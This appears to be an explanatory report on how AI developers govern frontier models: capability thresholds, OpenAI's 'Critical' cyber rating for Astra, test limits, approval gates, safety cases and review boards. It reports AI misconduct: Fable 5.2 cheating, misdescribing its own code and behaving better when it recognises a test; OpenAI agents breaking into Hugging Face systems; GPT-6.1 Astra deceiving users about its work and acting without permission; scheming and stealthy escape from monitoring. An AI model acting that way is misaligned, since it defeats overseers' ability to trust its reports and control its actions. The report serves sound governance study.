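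Before it had a firmer answer, OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter security rules. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical.

A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish.

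OpenAI had three main kinds of evidence. The first was ExploitBench, a public benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen answers during training, and a test on known flaws is weak evidence of whether a model can find unknown ones. So OpenAI built a private test from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in V8, a widely used piece of browser software. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

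Expert-led assessments, the third kind, bear most directly on the definition. In these, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

It is still unclear how many systems count as "many". OpenAI described one browser and one operating system in the expert assessments, and didn't say how many would have been enough. Leaving Astra at High would have been a poor decision, because browsers and operating systems are among the most carefully defended software, and a model that can break both can probably break much else. But OpenAI reached its conclusion by judgement, and a company keener to avoid the Critical label could have read "many" more strictly and chosen High.

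Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests with prompts designed to get round its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other protections, such as filters and account monitoring, must catch the remaining requests, roughly one in twelve. OpenAI judged the combination good enough for release, but at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Its framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but doesn't specify how much may get through. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had objected that the framework's sections on safeguards give no level of assurance and so commit the company to little.

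Astra also showed that parts of the framework were unfinished. OpenAI had expected to update it before any of its models became Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way, but two weeks later OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds.

The rule about halting development was also hard to apply. OpenAI had paused some training after its agents, which did not include Astra, broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber test. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical, saying that new safety requirements were in place. Whether this complied with the framework depends on whether those requirements met the Critical standard that the 2025 text had left for later, and OpenAI was the judge of that. OpenAI's *Towards safety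 cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and says the company is working on a framework to codify this.

### Vague words and exact ones

"Many" is one of several vague words in these policies. OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on "meaningful" help, and Google DeepMind's first threshold for AI research depends on progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates. Two people could reasonably disagree about whether a model has reached either threshold.

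Anthropic has tried, with some difficulty, to define its threshold for AI research more exactly. Version 3.0 of its policy described a model that would compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the progress in what AI can do or doubling researchers' productivity, which might not double the results. In April 2026 Anthropic chose the first meaning. In its policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, so doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in a year.

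AI tools could greatly speed up research while other sources of progress decline, leaving the overall pace unchanged. In July, Anthropic decided that this would not count as the acceleration it had in mind, because the trend might continue. A model could therefore do much of a laboratory's research without crossing this part of the threshold. It would still cross the other part if it could replace the whole research staff at competitive cost.

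Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It is still better than a vague one, because people could find the gap and argue about it in public, which is hard to do with a phrase like "substantially accelerating".

### What tests can miss

Even a precise threshold has to be checked with a test, and a test shows only what a model did for the people running it. Others may get more out of the model with better tools, more attempts or further training. OpenAI therefore treats its test results as a lower bound on ability. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best supporting software available, to come closer to what a determined attacker could achieve.

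Developers do not always manage this. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated the models was low. Anthropic had also planned to keep a safety buffer of sixfold further scaling between a model's tested ability and a threshold, but dropped the plan because it could not predict the buffer confidently with its methods.

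Google DeepMind instead uses alert thresholds, which are meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The company can test more often if progress speeds up, and it can move an alert threshold if it concludes that the model is still far from the critical level. Moving a badly set threshold is reasonable, but the option also gives a company under pressure an easy way to dismiss a warning.

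Google DeepMind can get around the lower-bound problem for AI research by using its own progress as evidence, because it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into speeding up AI research than it does. Laboratories can't check a bioweapons threshold this way.

Benchmarks also stop measuring progress once a model gets a perfect score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so the test can't show how much more it could do, and a stronger successor would get the same score. Developers then have to write new tests, often after they have seen what the model can do. OpenAI built a harder test for Astra, but a less careful company could choose an easier one, which is a reason to have outsiders approve the replacement.

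### Manipulation and loss of control

Some risks have no agreed test. OpenAI's first framework had a Critical threshold for persuasion, which covered content that could convince almost anyone to act on certain beliefs. OpenAI dropped the category in the 2025 version, arguing that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to respond but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

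The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers manipulation again, though without tiers. In it, OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This is plausible for influence campaigns, because the harm depends on how many accounts spread a message and whom it reaches, which a laboratory test can't show. However, monitoring finds a campaign only after it has begun. Google DeepMind has a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, but calls it exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

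Loss of control is difficult to assess because a model could hide its behaviour. In OpenAI's Tier 3, a model is so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. A clean monitoring record therefore does not reliably distinguish a harmless model from a Tier 3 model that is hiding its behaviour. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, apart from the risks of self-improvement. Google DeepMind includes this uncertainty in its definition of the tracked level for stealth, which a model reaches when, without extra safeguards, the company "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control.

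Anthropic's threshold for sabotage partly avoids the problem by also considering how a model is used. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for acting independently and deceptively. A developer can check what it has given a model access to, even though it may struggle to measure how deceptive the model is.

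### Rating the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed outside comparison so far. It scores the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Scores for each criterion range from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment, and companies scored lower for writing "we may consider" than for "we will". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

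The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42, an Emirati company, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a good deal by adopting what others already do.

No company scored even 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Because of this same gap, OpenAI had to decide for itself whether it was tolerable for one request in twelve to get past Astra's refusals. Nearly all companies scored close to zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody had yet listed.

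Anthropic's score of 34% rates the promises in its framework, not how safe the company is. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company might do more or less than it promises, that scoring involves judgement, and that their organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write the framework that came third. Rankings also change with the method. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, which also looks at companies' wider safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% but Meta only 5%.

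The scores are also out of date for the leading companies. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy. The company has since replaced lists of future controls with arguments, which would probably lower its score for specificity, and added Risk Reports, which might win back some points for transparency. Google DeepMind has since added its tracked levels, and OpenAI has added its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

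Stelling and colleagues also report that a draft framework from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, contained specific thresholds, and that the company's Grok 4 model exceeded those for cyber ability. The final version, published in August 2025, left the thresholds out.

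## Approval gates: the evidence a system needs to reach production

A risk tier or a capability threshold fixes how strict the checks must be. At a gate, someone applies those checks to one version of one system and decides whether it may go further. Here, with invented figures, is the last gate the hospital's reply tool might face before production, meaning live use by real staff and patients:

| Part | What it settles | Reply tool |
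|---|---|---|
| Entry criteria | What must exist before anyone looks at the request | A fixed version number, a named owner, a finished self-assessment |
| Evidence | What the team must show | Nurses rated 500 drafts from this version and found no dangerous instruction |
| Decider | Who can refuse | The chief nursing officer |
| Outcomes | What the decider can order | Pass; pass with conditions, such as adult patients only; return for more work; stop |
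| Expiry | When the approval ends | After twelve months, or when the version changes |

An approval gate needs a standard that the results can fall short of and someone with the authority to refuse approval. Organisations often use the word "gate" for milestones and checklists, which are weaker. A milestone is a point in a schedule, such as connecting the tool to the records system by March, and a team can reach it late but can't fail it. A checklist records that people did certain things, so a team can truthfully tick "safety test completed" even if the system did badly on the test.

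An approval gate also needs outcomes between yes and no. Few people want to cancel a project that is nearly ready, so a decision-maker whose only alternative is to reject it will probably approve it. OpenAI's *Updating our preparedness framework* describes an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, that can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections before the company's leadership decides. OpenAI also promises to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges, so an approval can lapse because of such evidence as well as on a set date.

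In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, while it ran smaller experiments to gather more evidence that its models behave as intended. This was an expensive "return" outcome. OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough, so it is hard for an outsider to judge whether a company passes such a gate because it has enough evidence or because it has tired of waiting.

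### One version's route to production

Suppose the company that sells the reply tool wants to release a new version. The company serves several hundred hospitals, which together send it 500,000 requests a day.

In development, engineers can change the model, its instructions and its connected tools, and try them on made-up messages. Once they have a version worth testing, they register it. The registry stores everything that makes up the version under one number, along with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files. Without this step, a team could test one version and release another. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, describes several systems that use hashes to expose undocumented changes. A company that rents its model from a frontier developer over the internet can't fingerprint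 the model itself and must rely on the developer's version name.

Automated tests come next. The new version answers thousands of stored messages, including some where a bad reply would be dangerous, such as one from a patient who mentions chest pain while asking about a bill. No one can read thousands of drafts for every small change, so another language model often grades them. But one of the reviewed studies found that a language model's verdicts can change when someone reorders the prompts and examples, so the same version could pass on one run and fail on the next. The company could grade each draft several times in different orders and send those with conflicting grades to a nurse.

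The version then moves to staging, a copy of the live system with fictional patients. Here the team finds faults that have little to do with the model, such as a draft that appears in the wrong patient's record.

In shadow running, the new version receives real messages at the same time as the old one, but nobody uses its drafts. The company sees how it handles real spelling mistakes and confusion, at no risk to patients beyond the extra handling of their data. Shadow running can't show how nurses will react, though. If the new drafts are more fluent, nurses may check them less carefully.

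Running a tool in shadow mode also solves a problem that Nirujan and colleagues describe in clinical monitoring. If a tool warns that a patient will deteriorate and staff prevent it, the records show no deterioration and the warning looks like a false alarm. Nobody acts on a shadow tool's warnings, so the company can compare them with what happened. This works less well for the dosing tool, because the records show only how patients did on the pharmacist's dose, not how they would have done on the model's.

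After that, the company sends 1% of live requests, or 5,000 a day, to the new version and uses its replies. Once somebody notices a problem, the company can return those requests to the old version within minutes. Software can detect some problems quickly. A phishing detector in the review flagged a change in its incoming data within 18 seconds, but a wrong instruction to a patient may go unnoticed for weeks. The company moves to full production only when the small release has produced enough evidence, and it can partly calculate how much it needs.

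### How a written policy blocks a release

Each step can end in a gate, and software can hold some of those gates shut. Engineers call the method policy as code. Take a hospital policy that clinicians must review an adequate sample of drafts before release and find them safe. A computer can't apply that sentence until someone decides what the words mean:

| Words in the policy | What the release software checks |
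|---|---|
| "Clinicians" | Two people on the nursing register signed the record |
| "An adequate sample" | The record contains at least 500 rated drafts |
| "Find them safe" | No draft has the rating "dangerous" |
| "Before release" | The fingerprint in the record matches the version awaiting release, and the record is less than 90 days old |

If any check fails, the release command does nothing. It also does nothing if the record is missing, which is why engineers call the gate fail-closed. In a scheme by Butt, Iqbal and Arshad, which Nirujan and colleagues include, such checks apply to data preparation, training, validation, release and operation, and each one leaves a signed record for auditors. Another scheme sets the checks by risk tier, with human approval and fairness tests for high-risk models and a lighter route for the rest.

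A gate that fails closed blocks urgent repairs as well as reckless releases when the records system breaks down. The hospital therefore needs an emergency override, and someone should read the log of who used it.

The software also can't check whether the two nurses read the drafts. Five hundred ratings entered in twenty minutes would satisfy every rule in the table. The hospital could add a rule about time, but somebody could satisfy it by leaving the window open without reading. Nirujan and colleagues describe a more general "policy-to-code gap", in which people interpret the same principle differently when they turn it into rules, and the rules go out of date as regulations and models change.

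### How well researchers have tested these controls

Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies. Many propose an architecture or test a prototype, but fewer follow a control through long-term use in a production system. The studies cover human oversight less than auditing and compliance, and few give a concrete way to assign responsibility or fit human decisions into the workflow.

Everyday practice seems to lag further behind. One study in the review, of 53,925 open-source software projects, found that developers were much keener on simple tools for tracking experiments than on tools for validating models after deployment or detecting drift. Another found that even in 85 projects that already used software libraries for purposes such as fairness, privacy and explanation, developers rarely logged the fairness measures or privacy settings that an auditor would want. Private systems in hospitals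 and banks may be better, but no team can base an approval gate on a measure it doesn't record.

At the full-text stage, the two screeners' agreement on which papers to include had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.28, much closer to chance than to perfect agreement. A different pair might well have chosen a different 44 papers. This probably doesn't undermine the main finding, because the review favoured papers with technical detail and proper evaluation, and the papers it left out are unlikely to be better tested. So there is good reason to think that software can block a release automatically, but little evidence on whether organisations that use such blocks have fewer harmful releases.

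### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the new version of the reply tool makes a dangerous mistake in a fraction *p* of requests. If the requests are independent, the chance that *n* of them produce no such mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the company tests *n* requests and sees no dangerous mistakes, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. At any higher rate, the company would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one.

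Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this result the rule of three.

To show that the rate of dangerous mistakes is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 requests without one. If the new version handles 1% of 500,000 daily requests, that takes six days. A hospital sending 2,000 replies a week would need 15 weeks if the new version wrote every reply, or almost 29 years if it wrote 1% of them. Small organisations can't produce this kind of evidence alone, so they have to get it from the vendor or pool their results.

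A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the company would need roughly 47,000 requests, or nine and a half days. It should decide before the trial whether to allow this extension. A team that keeps extending the trial until the figures look good will pass bad versions more often than the intended 5%.

Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 50 dangerous mistakes a day at full traffic. To show fewer than one a day, the company would need 1.5 million requests without a dangerous mistake, which would take 300 days at 1% of traffic.

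All these figures hold only if somebody notices every failure. If nurses catch only half of the dangerous drafts, the bound doubles to 6/*n* and the trial must last twelve days instead of six. Checking 30,000 drafts at a minute each takes 500 hours. The trial must also resemble later use, and a six-day trial leaves out one day of the week. If that day is Sunday, when fewer staff are on duty and patients with urgent problems may have nobody else to write to, the trial could miss the riskiest requests.

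### Where counting fails

For a fatal mistake, the hospital might want a rate below 1 in 10 million. Showing that would take 30 million trials without one, or more than 16 years at 5,000 trials a day. This method can't be used for the disasters that capability thresholds are meant to prevent, such as an epidemic, because the developer would have to release the model and see how often it helped to cause one.

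The calculation also fails for attackers, because they don't send typical requests. If a model fails on 1 in 10,000 ordinary messages, someone who sends 10,000 varied messages has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it. Failure rates also depend on how hard the attacker tries. Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark of 1,054 attacks that hide instructions in text an AI agent reads. The attacks succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4 about a quarter of the time, and more often when the attacker reinforced the hidden instruction. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the figure is weak evidence about current models. Even for a newer model, a score on a fixed set of attacks wouldn't show how it would do against someone who keeps inventing new ones.

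Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice gave two Anthropic models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

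Across a wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model, so a gate based on that score would have favoured it. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and in some cases it misdescribed its own code so convincingly that peralice at first thought the grader was wrong. Peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative, but a drop from 34% to 7% is large.

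Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They gave six models long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle, and compared the results with those from similar situations in real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correctly describing what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, and a wrong description shifted the rate the other way. The gap was largest in the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

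A test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, depending on what the model infers about the tester's aims. This undermines the rule of three, because if the model behaves differently outside tests, thirty thousand clean results don't show how it will behave in production, and another thirty thousand won't help. Shadow running avoids part of the problem, because a model that only reads and writes text has little evidence that nobody will use its draft. This is harder with an agent, because its actions would normally have effects. The team must simulate the results of those actions, and unrealistic results may reveal the test.

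Developers have responded by using more than one kind of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and with audits designed to provoke bad behaviour. Outsiders are also starting to check the tests. Transluce, a research organisation, said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff would spend six weeks at OpenAI studying how well the company's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly).

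### Safety cases

Industries that can't wait for accident statistics to show whether a system is safe use safety cases. A safety case consists of a claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use, evidence for the claim, and an explanation of why the evidence supports it. It should also include the conditions under which the argument no longer holds. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. The paper cites a 2014 finding that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that splits a large claim into smaller ones until each is supported by data.

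Here is a short safety case for the hospital's dosing tool, again with invented results:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On one ward, fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the tool's doses of a particular blood thinner will be dangerous when they reach the patient |
| Argument | A dangerous dose reaches the patient only if the model proposes it and the pharmacist approves it |
| Evidence on the model | In 3,000 past cases it proposed no dangerous dose, so its rate is at most about 1 in 1,000 |
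| Evidence on the pharmacists | They caught all 30 dangerous doses that the hospital planted in their normal work, so they miss at most about 1 in 10 |
| The argument lapses if | The version changes; staff use the tool for another ward or drug; a pharmacist has to approve more than 20 doses an hour; a dangerous dose reaches a patient; or six months pass |

Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 10,000. The hospital reached this figure with 3,030 trials, while counting alone would have taken 30,000. However, its confidence that both bounds hold is about 90% instead of 95%.

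The saving depends on pharmacists catching the model's real mistakes as reliably as the planted ones, and they could easily miss more of the real ones. Suppose a patient's kidneys are failing but the latest blood result hasn't reached the record. The model proposes too high a dose, and the pharmacist, looking at the same record, sees nothing wrong and approves it. The second check adds almost nothing for mistakes like this, so the hospital can't claim much better than 1 in 1,000.

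A good reviewer would find this gap, because the argument is written down and they can ask when both checks might fail together. The hospital could then make the software refuse to propose any dose if the last kidney result is more than a day old. It would test that block, add it to the case and recalculate.

Software can also detect several of the lapse conditions and switch the tool off. Nirujan and colleagues describe a similar safeguard in a safety case for a car's emergency braking system, where a monitor checks for camera images unlike those the system was designed to handle and can stop the system from acting on them. The review also includes railway and aviation proposals in which monitoring of the live system triggers a new safety evaluation.

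### The argument over safety cases for frontier AI

In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues urged developers to set up processes for writing and reviewing safety cases. They wanted governments to encourage this, support research and outside reviewers, and consider using safety cases to judge whether companies comply with future regulation. They conceded that it was still largely unclear what a frontier safety case would look like.

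Safety cases suit a fast-moving technology because a regulator can set a goal and make the developer show that it has met that goal. A regulator that instead lists required tests has to rewrite the list when models outgrow them, as Astra outgrew ExploitBench. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both included safety cases in their frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research programme in 2024.

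Feakins and colleagues, who come from the engineering field that developed safety cases, think AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the method. Their main complaint is that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of deployment. A developer finishes a model, looks for dangerous behaviour and argues that the model is safe because the tests found none. Aircraft makers also run tests, including simulated bird strikes, but they argue that an aeroplane is safe by pointing to years of design decisions that reduce the chance of a crash, rather than to the lack of crashes during testing. For a language model, the equivalent evidence would include what the developer removed from the training data, why it chose a particular training method, and the results of monitoring the model until its retirement.

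Work on test recognition strengthens this criticism. An argument that rests mainly on good behaviour in tests is weak if the model can recognise the tests. Decisions about training data and tool access don't have this weakness, because they hold whether or not the model detects that it is being observed.

Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a company decides to release a system and then writes a document to justify it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had criticised safety cases for their effect on people's thinking and argued that developers should focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is largely a way of gathering evidence throughout development. That answers the objection in principle, but the warning about paper safety comes from their own field, which still produces such documents after decades of experience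 with the proper method.

Their simpler remedies include a hazard log, which lists every known danger, what the team has done about it and what remains to be done. A named risk owner then accepts the remaining risk or pays to reduce it further. In their example, OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research reported a training method that cut scheming, or covertly pursuing the wrong goals, from over 10% to under 1%. A named person would have to accept the remaining risk, and should also ask whether the model had detected that it was being tested, since the rate outside tests might be higher.

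Their answer on catastrophic risk is less convincing. They note that even a tiny chance of an existential catastrophe seems to make the risk infinite, and suggest that a British legal principle eases the problem. The principle requires a company to reduce risks until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This works for a chemical plant, but it is hard to say what cost would be grossly disproportionate to preventing human extinction, so a developer and its critics could apply the principle and reach opposite conclusions.

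The worked example in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* has a similar difficulty. Its top claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and it considers two dangers under that claim: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims. Feakins and colleagues offer these as illustrations, but a real case would need some reason to believe that the list of dangers was complete. Stelling and colleagues found that hardly any companies do much to look for dangers that nobody has listed yet.

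OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines concern safety cases for training runs, before there is a finished model to test. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the details. A case should cover how training avoids teaching bad behaviour, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors the run. The company should find and fix tasks that reward cheating, and track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. It should also keep tamper-proof records of what its agents do. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically, which is a fail-closed gate inside the training process.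 A newly discovered problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

This answers some of what Feakins and colleagues asked for, because the argument starts during development and has conditions under which it lapses. It also fits OpenAI's wider approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which relies on containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse once outsiders have access. But a case written before a run can offer little evidence of what the model will be able to do at the end of it, so the case has to rest mostly on containment. It may fail if the model turns out much more capable than expected, which is when the company needs it.

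The guidelines also require a dissent report. After the training team finishes its case, someone else looks for flaws in it and estimates the risk separately, and the team must respond before senior reviewers decide. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, so it is too early to know how well this works. A dissent report is a good defence against paper safety because it makes someone responsible for finding flaws, but the dissenter works for the company that wants to continue the run.

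## Review boards: who may say no

A dissent report can protect people only if someone who reads it can stop the run. Many organisations give this role to a review board, but boards with similar names can have very different powers.

### Advice, veto and decision

If a hospital board thinks the reply tool isn't ready, its power to stop the launch depends on its role. If the board can only advise, the chief nursing officer may read its objection and launch the tool anyway. If it has a veto, it can stop the launch, but the officer can still refuse to launch a tool the board has approved. If it decides subject to appeal, its decision stands unless a named senior person, such as the chief executive, overturns it.

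An advisory board that misses a meeting does not delay a launch, but a board with the power to decide keeps the tool out of use until it answers. A late board with a veto delays the launch if its consent is required, but not if the launch can go ahead unless the board objects. The hospital should state in writing which rule applies.

A board that can only advise has little power when a company badly wants to go ahead. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board and in 2019 took its advice not to put face recognition on the cameras. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing them anyway. Nine board members resigned, which led Axon to pause the project but left them unable to use the same pressure again.

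In March 2019, Google announced an eight-member external council on AI ethics. The council was to meet four times that year and had no power to block a product. More than two thousand employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it. Because the council had reviewed nothing, its failure is evidence about how to choose members rather than about the value of outside advice.

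### Designing a board

A board's formal power is worth little if its members can't see the evidence or if they all work for the person who wants to launch. The hospital might settle the main choices like this:

| Choice | A possible rule | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | A nurse, a pharmacist, a security engineer, a statistician and a patient | A fault that nobody present knows how to spot |
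| Independence | No member reports to the head of the team that built or bought the tool | Members judging their own manager's project |
| Access to evidence | Members can use the tool and read its raw test results | A decision based on the team's slides |
| Quorum | Four of the five, including a clinician | Two enthusiasts approving the tool in August |
| Deadline | Ten working days, after which the case goes to the chief executive | Cases that wait indefinitely |
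| Written reasons | One page, with any dissent attached | Decisions that nobody can check later |
| Escalation | One written appeal, with a written answer | Private lobbying |

Some of these rules conflict. A strictly independent board may lack expertise, because the people who built the reply tool understand it best. The hospital can have the builders present the case and answer questions, then leave before the vote.

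Review boards need to take particular care over what happens to cases they haven't decided by the deadline. Approving these cases automatically gives teams a reason to submit long, confusing files, while refusing them automatically lets the board stop a project without giving a reason. Sending late cases to a named person avoids both problems, as long as that person doesn't simply approve them all.

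Access is often the hardest point to negotiate, especially for outsiders. Transluce's study of OpenAI's alignment tests from inside the company is part of a pilot that began in November 2026 and also includes Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for dispute resolution, conflict-of-interest disclosure and cool-off periods. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Conflict-of-interest rules make an assessor's opinion more trustworthy, but they can't make up for evidence the assessor never sees.

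### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise. The CEO, or someone the CEO names, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the residual risk.

OpenAI's leadership can decide without the group's participation, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This prevents a few members from blocking a release by never finishing their review, but it also allows leadership to launch without waiting for an inconvenient review.

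OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for renewable one-year terms. It could therefore remove a member who objects too often by not renewing their term, though nothing in the framework suggests that this has happened. Leadership also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The framework sets no quorum and does not require members to come from outside the product side. The group can ask outside specialists for an opinion, and OpenAI promises to document its reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation.

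The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board of directors sits above leadership. The committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. This gives the board real power to say no, but only if the directors learn of a problem in time. Reversing a launch is also harder than preventing one, since customers may already depend on the model. These arrangements may change when OpenAI finishes rewriting the framework.

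### Who decides at Anthropic

At Anthropic, specialists draft a Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must then agree on whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans. The officer is a staff member who runs the safety policy day to day. According to Anthropic, the job includes approving relevant training and release decisions, checking major contracts against the policy, settling unclear wording and receiving reports of breaches.

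Because the chief executive and the officer must both approve a Risk Report, the officer appears to have a veto. That veto depends on the officer keeping the job, though, and the policy's governance rules don't stop the chief executive from appointing a more agreeable officer. The rules offer some protection against an officer who breaks them. Staff can report the officer's conduct to a member of the board of directors, and an outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its procedures.

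The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear of the decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. The Trust, a separate body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect directors. Both bodies must explicitly approve going ahead when the case for it depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The extra check is sensible because a company could use its rivals' behaviour to excuse its own risky releases.

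In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewing organisation and the people conducting the review may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and everyone above them in their organisation also may not have relatives, partners or housemates at the company. Anthropic wants to avoid reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI companies, which rules out some of the people who know most about testing models.

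Anthropic must obtain an outside review, even if the Trust has not requested one, when a Risk Report covers a model above its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each declare, without the others' agreement, that the omissions are this serious.

The timing limits what an external review can do. The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and has 30 days to comment publicly. By then the chief executive and the officer have already approved it. A damning review could embarrass Anthropic into changing its decision, but waiting for the review doesn't delay anything. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing the review before the board and the Trust consider the report, which would make the review much more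 useful.

Neither company needs an outsider's consent for an ordinary release. OpenAI's chief executive can approve a model alone, while Anthropic's needs the agreement of one employee. I would not dismiss this modest difference, because a bad decision at Anthropic would need a second person's signature.

### The refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release within weeks. Zeff (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than the company's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Researchers had raised concerns about it during internal testing.

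Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons for the cancellation. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the cancellation the same day.

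Jain explained the decision but may not have made it. If OpenAI followed its framework, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and the chief executive or a delegate decided. The stated grounds were that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less honest and less obedient than the model it was meant to replace, which a company can check by running the same tests on both. Nobody suggested that it had become too good at making weapons, and the grounds had little to do with the capability thresholds that take up most of the framework.

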